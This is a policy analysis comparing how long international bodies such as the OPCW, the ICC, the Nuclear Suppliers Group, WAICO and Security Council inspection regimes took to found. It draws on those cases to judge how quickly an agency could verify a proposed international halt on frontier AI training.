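The draft is also silent on how long the agency would take to set up. The article that creates the Coalition Technical Body gives no date by which it must have staff. The draft does contain a detailed timetable for finding chips, which starts on the day the agreement enters into force:

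| Size of chip cluster, in H100 chips or equivalent | Time it would need to reach the banned training limit | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to train a forbidden model. This is sensible, because a few big sites hold most of the chips and are hard to hide. The timetable does not quite match Article V, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. In the appendix, Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to continue for two years.

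The agency would have to start hiring before Day 1, because international staff would need to be at the major data centers that day. Scher and colleagues assume that governments would already have tracked their larger clusters, trained inspectors and prepared secure buildings, but they do not estimate how long this would take. Their plan could start without new technology. They think that chips with reliable built-in monitoring are two to five years away, and they rely on people and cameras at the sites until then.

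An appendix describes a six-stage path that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, continues with information sharing and trial inspections, and reaches the full agreement at stage four. The stages have no dates, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Even a treaty between two powers can take years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it intermittently for nine years, and it entered into force only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. It took this long even though the two sides inspected each other and so did not need a new inspectorate.

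### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1968 to 1992

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. In 1968 the disarmament committee in Geneva put both kinds on its agenda. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. Negotiators finished a treaty on biological weapons in 1971, and it opened for signature in 1972.

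That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it. A chemical weapons ban that included inspections took 21 years longer to negotiate in the same forum. Inspections weren't the only difference, since armies thought chemical weapons more useful in battle and held large stocks of them. But verification was the main technical obstacle to the chemical treaty, and the biological treaty had no verification provisions.

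In the late 1970s, American and Soviet diplomats tried and failed to agree on a bilateral ban on chemical weapons. In March 1980 the Geneva committee, which had about forty members and decided by consensus, set up a working group on chemical weapons. The group spent its first few years mostly working out what a treaty would have to cover.

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush brought a complete American draft treaty to Geneva. It would have let inspectors visit suspected government sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union had always treated such inspections as licensed spying, and some observers suspected that Washington had included the clause because it expected Moscow to reject it. The draft still gave negotiators a starting point, and they kept a shared "rolling text" that they updated after each round.

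The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced in August 1987 that the Soviet Union would accept compulsory inspections at short notice. In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with poison gas at Halabja, which increased public pressure for a ban. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the military rivalry that had driven the stockpiling.

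A large obstacle remained because the United States wanted to keep a small stock of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the treaty. Bush, by then president, gave up this demand in May 1991 and called for a finished treaty within a year. Negotiators adopted the text about sixteen months later, on 3 September 1992. They could work that fast because most of the text already existed.

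### Why inspection took so long to negotiate

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ink and textile dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. Inspectors had to look beyond weapons factories to catch the easiest way to cheat, but they could not have afforded to watch every chemical plant. Negotiators spent years sorting chemicals into lists by danger and deciding how much of each a factory could make before it had to declare its work or admit inspectors. They put these rules in a verification annex that is longer than the main text of the treaty.

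Governments and companies also had secrets to protect. Once Moscow had accepted short-notice inspections, American officials began to worry about foreign inspectors at their own military sites. In 1991 the United States and three allies proposed a weaker inspection system than the one Bush had brought to Geneva in 1984. Chemical companies feared losing trade secrets, and several governments held trial inspections at factories to learn how much inspectors could see and whether they needed to see all of it.

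Negotiators settled on "managed access". The host of a challenge inspection has to let the team in, but it may cover sensitive equipment, lock away papers and switch off computers, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it into the suspected site. Some evidence could disappear in that time, although traces of a chemical weapon are hard to remove completely.

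An AI agency would face the same two problems. Companies use the same chips to train a new model and to run an old one, and data centers hold military secrets, customer records and the models themselves. MIRI's team borrowed its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened the deadline for access to 24 hours. The team also proposes less intrusive methods for sensitive sites, such as automated monitoring in place of foreign inspectors.

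The work done in Geneva could save AI negotiators some time. They could start from the existing rules for managed access, and chips are probably easier to track than a liquid that thousands of factories make. But no one yet has a proven way to check what a large data center is computing without exposing its secrets. Copying treaty language would not provide one, and any method would have to satisfy both the United States and China.

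### From signature to the first inspections

When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, 130 states signed within three days. The convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. No particular state had to ratify it first, not even the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles.

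Many officials expected the treaty to be in force by early 1995. Parliaments took longer, and Hungary deposited the 65th ratification only on 31 October 1996. This meant the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the two countries with the most chemical weapons took part.

The fixed date put pressure on the United States. If it stayed out, it would have no seat on the OPCW's first council, and its chemical companies would face restrictions on trade with members. The companies lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed, and the United States ratified the next day. China ratified in the same week and Russia in November. By comparison, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required 44 listed states to ratify, and it has never entered into force.

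A halt agency could not easily use the same tactic of threatening to go ahead without the United States. The threat was credible for the chemical weapons ban because the ban would have been worth having among the other members, but a halt on superintelligence would be worth little without the United States.

The OPCW could begin work quickly because a Preparatory Commission, paid for by the signatory states, had been working in The Hague since February 1993. In the four years before the treaty entered into force, the commission wrote inspection manuals, chose and tested equipment, designed declaration forms, and planned how to recruit and train inspectors. Hungary's ratification then fixed the start date six months ahead. Inspectors had finished training when the treaty entered into force, and the first inspections took place in June 1997.

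The OPCW began operating within a few weeks of its treaty's entry into force, but only after more than four years of preparation, during which its preparatory commission could not inspect weapons. This is probably the best precedent for MIRI's draft, which would have inspectors at data centers on Day 1. An AI commission might need less than four years, especially if it could borrow staff from national AI institutes, but it would still have to exist well before the treaty took effect.

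Routine inspections of private industry took longer in some countries. The United States did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Most American data centers are private, so Congress could delay an AI agency's inspections in the same way unless it passed the domestic law along with the treaty.

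Nearly every country eventually joined the OPCW, which has 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Israel signed the convention but has not ratified it, Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Syria stayed out until 2013. No member requested a challenge inspection, the power that had taken longest to negotiate, in the OPCW's first quarter-century. Supporters can argue that the threat of one was enough to deter cheating, but governments may also have been reluctant to accuse one another formally. That reluctance would be a greater problem for an AI halt, in which a single missed violation could matter.

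### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It took even longer to found than the OPCW, counting from the first official request. On 9 December 1948, the day it adopted the Genocide Convention, the UN General Assembly asked its legal experts to study whether states should create such a court.

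Committees drafted statutes for the court in 1951 and 1953. The General Assembly then put the project aside because states could not agree on a definition of aggression. They agreed on one in 1974, but with the Cold War still going on, nobody took up the court again.

In August 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN General Assembly to reconsider creating an international criminal court. Its prime minister, Arthur Robinson, wanted the court to try international drug traffickers, whom small states struggled to prosecute on their own. The UN's International Law Commission produced a draft in 1994. By then the Security Council had created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which showed that an international criminal court could work.

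A conference in Rome settled the final text in five weeks, from 15 June to 17 July 1998, the same length as the final conferences of the WHO and the IAEA. The court did not get the power over drug trafficking that Robinson had wanted. The main dispute was over who could start a case. The United States wanted the Security Council, where it has a veto, to control which cases went forward, while a large group of European, African and Latin American states wanted an independent prosecutor.

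The conference ended this dispute by voting. The statute passed by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against it. The statute needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, again without naming particular countries. Ten states deposited theirs together on 11 April 2002, which took the total past 60, and it took effect on 1 July.

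The court had no judges, prosecutor or cases when its treaty entered into force. Members elected the first judges in early 2003, and the prosecutor took office that June. In March 2006 the Congolese authorities handed over the first suspect, the militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The court found him guilty of using child soldiers in March 2012. This first verdict came almost ten years after the treaty entered into force and more than 22 years after Trinidad and Tobago's request.

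The contrast with the OPCW arises partly because a court has to wait for crimes, gather evidence in countries at war, and persuade governments to arrest people, whereas the chemical inspectors had a list of sites to visit. A halt agency would resemble the OPCW in its routine inspections. But if a government refused to cooperate, the agency would depend on other states to act, much as the court does.

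The United States, China, Russia and India are outside the ICC. The United States signed in 2000 but told the UN in 2002 that it would not join. Russia also signed in 2000 and withdrew its signature in 2016, while China and India never signed. The court had 125 members at the start of 2025. It has issued warrants against powerful people but has often been unable to get them arrested.

Negotiators in Geneva drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, and the major powers joined it. In Rome, the majority outvoted the United States and China to adopt the ICC's statute, and neither country has joined. Voting can save time once most states agree, but it is of little use for an AI halt, which would need both countries to take part.

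This also weakens one of MIRI's smaller ideas. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the ICC statute's concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The court can normally try people only for crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens, so it generally could not try an American working in California or a Chinese citizen working in Beijing.

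### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has recently founded international bodies much faster. It proposed a global AI cooperation organization on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Just under a year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. No country had formally announced before the signing that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

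The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

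The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and ten African countries. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology site, not an obvious authority on treaties, but its list matches the regional totals that Stan took from Reuters. The leaders of three WAICO signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also backed the Norwegian and Finnish call, so some governments are willing to support more than one project.

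Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal post that relays a briefing by China's foreign ministry. The ministry's spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organization physically running.

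Xi announced in July that WAICO was established, the day after the signing and before China had ratified the agreement. The founding took less than a year if it ended with his announcement, but it will take longer if it ends when the agreement enters into force. How much longer depends on the number of ratifications required, which Xinhua's reports on the signing and the launch do not mention. If China was the first to ratify, as the spokesman's words suggest, the agreement could have been in force by November only if it required one or two ratifications.

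WAICO's announced work is modest. When China proposed the organization, a Chinese official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November, the spokesman's priorities were practical cooperation and helping poorer countries build their AI skills and resources. None of this work requires inspectors or would oblige a company to stop training a model.

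China used a similar approach for the International Organization for Mediation, which helps settle disputes between states, between states and foreign businesses, and between companies from different countries. A preparatory office opened in Hong Kong in February 2023, and 33 countries signed the founding convention there on 30 May 2025. The convention needed only three ratifications and entered into force at the end of August, three months after the signing. The organization began operating that October.

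Its members also gave up very little by joining, because mediation requires the consent of both sides and the mediator cannot impose a settlement. No G7 country was among the first signatories. Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement.

### Did weak powers buy the speed?

| Body | Starting event | To adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Ratifications needed |
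|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | working group in Geneva, March 1980 | 12 years 6 months | 4 years 8 months | 65 |
| ICC | Trinidad and Tobago's request, August 1989 | 8 years 11 months | just under 4 years | 60 |
| International Organization for Mediation | preparatory office, February 2023 | 2 years 3 months (to signature) | 3 months (from signature) | 3 |
| WAICO | China's proposal, July 2025 | just under 1 year (to signature) | China had ratified by November 2026 | not in Xinhua's reports |

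The two slow bodies, the OPCW and the ICC, can send inspectors into a country or put its citizens on trial, while the two fast ones offer services that members can decline. Four cases are too few to prove that such powers cause delay, but the biological weapons treaty fits the pattern too. Negotiators finished it long before the chemical weapons treaty by leaving out inspections.

Having like-minded members seems to help a treaty take effect quickly, but it is not enough. The 120 states that voted for the ICC broadly agreed on what they wanted, but still needed almost four years to reach 60 ratifications, partly because many had to change their constitutions or criminal laws first. The landmine treaty went faster. Canada called for a ban in October 1996, and the treaty was in force by March 1999, after 40 ratifications. It was a binding ban on a weapon that many armies still used, but it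 created no inspectorate, and the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out.

The two recent bodies may also have formed quickly because a powerful country, China, wanted them, provided a headquarters and found partners who were glad to join. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China together could plausibly be an even stronger sponsor when recruiting other countries, because they could offer chips and threaten sanctions. But this would not help the two sponsors agree with each other on inspections, which is the part that took longest in Geneva.

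The low ratification threshold is easier to copy. The mediation body needed three ratifications, and an AI treaty could require only two, from the United States and China. This could save several years compared with the 1990s treaties, which needed 60 or 65, if two-thirds of the US Senate could be persuaded. The Senate took more than four years after signature to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though a Republican president had negotiated it and the chemical industry supported it.

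WAICO's members could also give it stronger powers later, as the IAEA's members did. They would first have to persuade the United States to join an organization based in Shanghai whose rules it did not help write. China trains frontier models, and nothing in WAICO's announced program would limit that training. Most other members have no frontier training to stop.

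## The case for a club of states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar bodies

Unlike China's new AI organization, a club could start with the few countries that make the chips needed for frontier training. Clubs usually have no treaty for parliaments to ratify. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, first met eleven months after the event that prompted it. Its members took almost three more years to publish their rules, and then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years.

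### Few members, no ratification

A club doesn't have to wait for states to ratify a treaty, which delayed the WHO by 20 months and the OPCW by more than four years. Each member applies the agreed policy under its own laws. Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that some work on AI may be feasible only in narrow coalitions, which can move faster than bodies with wide membership. They expect treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

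Treaties may also be harder to conclude than they were in the 1940s. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies, notes that formal commitments had a better chance at the end of the Second World War, whereas governments now rely on a mix of formal and informal bodies. If so, a new treaty would probably take longer than the WHO's schedule suggests.

In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, draws on her experience to make a similar case. When crises broke out, she writes, governments decided what a new body had to do and set it up, rather than spending years negotiating communiqués or looking for the perfect institution. One of her examples is the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to fight money laundering.

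### A supply that others need

A club has more influence if its members control something that other countries can't easily get elsewhere. In the 1970s only a few countries could sell a nuclear reactor or a plant for enriching uranium, and a buyer had to accept their conditions or build its own.

Even fewer companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the circuits with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. The special memory these chips need comes mainly from two South Korean companies and an American one, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. Five governments acting together could therefore cut off most of the world's supply.

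The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already tried something like a supplier club for chip technology. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of their own machines. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules that September, eleven months after the American ones. The three governments never published a joint text.

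Klein and Patrick point out that a handful of countries dominate the development of advanced chips, but that governments cannot easily keep finished AI models within their borders. A chip club would therefore be better at limiting the training of new models than at controlling existing ones. That suits a halt, which is mainly about stopping training.

### Proposals to start with a coalition

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied four days later, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, that he had left out the UN. Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, but they don't want to wait for every UN member either. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency and say it could start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions,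 companies and civil society groups.

Their candidates to lead it include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. The agency would collect evidence, support common safety tests and help governments share information about dangerous models. It would not license every model, so it would be much weaker than a halt agency.

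Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. DCNews reported that Norway's Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused than the UN. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to help negotiate a global AI agreement and presents Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

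The G7 consists of rich democracies and could probably agree faster than the G20, but China is not a member. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and it also works by consensus.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974 to 1978

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which used heavy water from the United States. Neither country's conditions of sale prevented the test.

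Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which listed the equipment that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty should sell only under IAEA safeguards. But its list left out technology such as designs and know-how, and France, a major exporter, did not take part because it had refused to join the treaty.

*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) uses American files to trace how a new group formed. On 2 August 1974 Kissinger, then secretary of state, decided to bring the main exporters together. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries, and he chose the second. By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come only if France did, and Japan had not replied.

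French officials feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel. They agreed to take part only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments met in London on 25 April 1975. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the first meeting to that November, but the American files record earlier ones in April, June and September.

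In early November the seven settled their guidelines. A buyer would have to promise not to make nuclear explosives, protect the material against theft, and accept IAEA safeguards on any item on an agreed list. Sellers would show restraint in exporting plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

The group's seven members could not agree on whether a buyer had to put all its nuclear sites under safeguards or only the imported items. Canada wanted the stricter rule, but France rejected it and could block any decision, so the guidelines left the stricter rule out. Because the group was small, it had avoided a long drafting process, but a single government could still keep the rules weak.

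The guidelines stayed secret for two more years, although officials had recognized in 1975 that companies would need to see them to follow them. Meanwhile, eight more countries joined, and press leaks added to buyers' suspicions. In September 1977, the members agreed to publish the guidelines. Their letters reached the head of the IAEA on 11 January 1978, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (1978), and the IAEA issued the text that February.

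The group first met 11 months after India's test and agreed on guidelines just under 18 months after it. It put them on record with the IAEA about 3 years 8 months after the test, which is also how long passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA Statute's entry into force. Supporters of clubs can fairly reply that members were free to apply the guidelines before publishing them, but the secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell whether they were doing so.

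### Thirteen years without a meeting

The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) traces the break to France and the United States. France still refused the stricter safeguards rule and worried that further meetings would anger developing countries. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing, and his officials moved that argument to a separate international study. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue.

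Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at the time. Its buyers mostly avoided equipment made specially for nuclear work and bought dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and nuclear uses. One example was the inverter, an electrical device common in industry. Some inverters can run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, but the group's list did not cover them.

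In 1978 Britain decided to control these exports itself and then approached other governments one at a time. It avoided the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly to keep the Soviet Union from exploiting the issue and partly because France preferred informal talks. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart argues that the group did not become a functional body until the 1990s.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program brought the exporters back together. They met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group on dual-use goods. On 3 April 1992, 27 countries adopted controls on these goods after what the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) calls a year of intensive negotiations. In July, a British minister told Parliament that the countries meant to bring the controls into effect by the end of the year (Hansard (1992)). The members also finally agreed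 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, which had become easier because France was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The group wrote the dual-use rules in only about a year, but it finished them almost 18 years after India's test, even though officials had known about the gap since the 1970s. An AI club could have the same trouble if developers switched to chips or training methods that its list didn't cover, and it would have far less time to catch up.

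### Missiles, money laundering and ships

Other clubs took very different amounts of time to set up. President Ronald Reagan ordered work on controlling missile exports in November 1982, and the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, about 4 years 5 months later. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and of their parts. Space rockets use much of the same technology, so the seven had to decide how to stop missile programs without ending ordinary trade in space equipment.

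The Financial Action Task Force was much faster. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989, and nine months later, in April 1990, it issued 40 recommendations against money laundering. Banks and police already knew roughly how criminals moved money, and the recommendations left each government to write its own laws.

The Task Force also shows that a club can check its own members. Teams of experts from other countries visit each member and publish a report on how well it follows the recommendations. In 2000 the Task Force threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed to abolish them within months. That year the Task Force also published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative. Banks treated customers from listed places with more suspicion, which gave their governments a strong reason to change their laws.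 But both actions came about eleven years after the Task Force was founded.

The Proliferation Security Initiative was the fastest of the three to form. President George W. Bush announced it in Kraków on 31 May 2003, and 11 countries published its principles on 4 September, about three months later. Members promise to use their existing legal powers to stop ships and aircraft carrying weapons of mass destruction or parts for them. The initiative gives them no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas.

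In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Some American officials called this an early success for the initiative, while others said the operation had been under way separately. The parts came from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the engineer who had led Pakistan's centrifuge program during the years when the nuclear suppliers weren't meeting.

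### The network of AI institutes

Governments have already formed one club for AI safety. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they would cooperate on the science of AI safety by linking the national institutes that test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met six months later, on 20 November, in San Francisco. By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested a Meta model as a trial and found that even small differences in method could change the results.

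The network started quickly and could build on institutes that Britain and the United States had begun setting up only the year before. But its work was technical and voluntary. It could not require a company to hand over a model, and China was not a member.

The network's purpose then changed with its members' politics. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman and Hall suggest that an international agency could take over the network's shared testing methods and give poorer countries access to them. A halt agency would also need good tests, but the network has moved toward measurement and away from deciding what to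 do about a dangerous result.

| Club | Starting event | Finishing event | Founding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test, May 1974 | first meeting, April 1975 | 11 months |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test, May 1974 | guidelines sent for publication, January 1978 | 3 years 8 months |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Reagan's order, November 1982 | public announcement, April 1987 | 4 years 5 months |
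| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit, July 1989 | recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Bush's speech, May 2003 | principles, September 2003 | 3 months |
| Network of AI institutes | Seoul statement, May 2024 | first meeting, November 2024 | 6 months |

Nearly all these times measure how long it took to hold a meeting or produce a document, and none measures how long it took to set up a body that could inspect a site and order work there to stop.

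### Clubs mostly restrain outsiders

Critics object that most clubs have no inspectors, bind nobody and restrain outsiders more than their own members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) confirms much of this, stating that its guidelines are not legally binding, that it has no formal secretariat or general budget, and that each government decides for itself which exports to license.

The 1970s guidelines covered only exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Stewart found that one of Britain's stated aims in 1975 was to protect its own position as a nuclear weapon state. An AI club that copied this approach could stop countries with no AI industry from training superintelligence while leaving American companies free to train it.

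Members can also change their minds. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, although they had started meeting because of India's nuclear test. The IPS Journal essay gives an example from tax policy. Governments agreed through the OECD in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but the deal unraveled after Donald Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States.

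A supply club may lose power the longer it uses it, because outsiders look for other suppliers. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic, which then suspended the models for everyone. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that Carney took this as a reason to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. China has also spent heavily on its own chip industry since the American restrictions of 2022.

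Supporters reply that a club could temporarily slow a race while governments negotiate a treaty, and past clubs have caused some delay. Under American pressure, France canceled its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. This closed one route to a bomb, but Pakistan then relied on enrichment. In the early 1990s Argentina gave up the Condor II, a missile it had been developing with Egypt and Iraq. The missile regime had made parts harder to buy, but American pressure and a new Argentine government probably mattered at least as much.

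For AI, the delay might be shorter. A reactor needs new fuel, but chips a company already owns keep working for years. The largest clusters could reach MIRI's training limit within hours, so cutting off new chips would not stop a company that already had such a cluster. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same chips. A supply club could limit how fast the largest training runs grow, but enforcing a halt would still require inspecting existing data centers.

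### What a club without China could halt

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, from the start. Kissinger and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part, and it attended the first London meeting. The two governments could cooperate because both had nuclear weapons and neither wanted more countries to get them. China joined the group in 2004.

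A club of the United States and its allies could halt much frontier training just by banning it in their own laws, because most of the leading companies are American. The members could also keep the best chips from China, but China already trains frontier models with the chips it has. MIRI thinks a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. A chip embargo might lengthen that, but an American president would still have to stop American companies while Chinese ones continued. A club like this would more likely restrict China and leave its own members' training alone, as the 2022 export controls did.

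The middle powers could form a club without the United States or China, as Chesterman and Hall suggest. If the Netherlands and Taiwan joined, the members could in theory stop the supply of new advanced chips to both countries, but this is very unlikely. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr.

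If the United States and China were both in the club, they could make it very hard for anyone else to enter the race. They might agree on this fairly quickly, since neither wants another competitor. But each would still need a way to check the other's data centers, which refusing to sell chips to third countries would not provide.

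## The case for shortcuts: Security Council mandates, two-power deals and interim bodies

Inspectors can start work within weeks if the most powerful governments want them to. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later. Supporters of shortcuts argue that if the United States and China wanted an AI halt, they could start enforcing it almost as quickly by skipping or postponing most of the usual steps. In November 2026 Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither government has announced plans for inspections.

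### Iraq, 1991

The UN Security Council can give orders that every UN member must obey. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it act against threats to international peace, and no parliament has to ratify its decisions. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Council set its terms for a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare what it had and where it was kept. The resolution created a UN Special Commission to inspect and disarm Iraq, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA.

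Iraq accepted three days later. An IAEA team working with the commission began the first inspection in mid-May, about six weeks after the resolution, and the commission's first chemical weapons team followed in June. Governments lent the commission weapons experts and aircraft, so it did not have to recruit and train a permanent staff first.

These inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without warning and take documents away. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi guards kept another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because it refused to hand back papers on the nuclear weapons program. The Council backed the inspectors, and Iraq let them leave with the papers.

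Iraq tolerated the inspections because it had just lost a war. It could not legally sell its oil until it had disarmed, American aircraft could bomb it again, and it had no veto in the Security Council. Even so, it hid its biological weapons program until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. By then the permanent members disagreed about what to do with Iraq.

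The Council could not impose inspections like these on the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution. But if both agreed on a halt, the Council could quickly extend it to everyone else. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. A similar resolution could order governments to ban training runs above a set size and create a commission to check compliance. But Britain, France or Russia could still veto it, and a country that hadn't lost a war might refuse to admit the inspectors.

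### The Yugoslavia tribunal, 1993

In February 1993 the Security Council decided to create a court for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, where fighting was still going on. UN lawyers wrote the court's statute in about ten weeks. The Council approved it on 25 May, and the tribunal legally existed from that day, without the wait for ratifications that delayed the International Criminal Court.

The tribunal then needed 17 months to issue its first indictment. Its judges took office in November 1993, but the first prosecutor left for a government job in Venezuela, and the Council did not agree on a replacement until July 1994. That November the new prosecutor, Richard Goldstone, charged Dragan Nikolić, the commander of a Bosnian prison camp. The tribunal had no police, and foreign troops in the region did not start arresting suspects until 1997.

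An AI agency created by the Council would also have to find staff and money and persuade governments to cooperate.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Two powers with Security Council vetoes can still agree to inspect each other. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The US Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. It entered into force on 1 June, and inspections began on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing.

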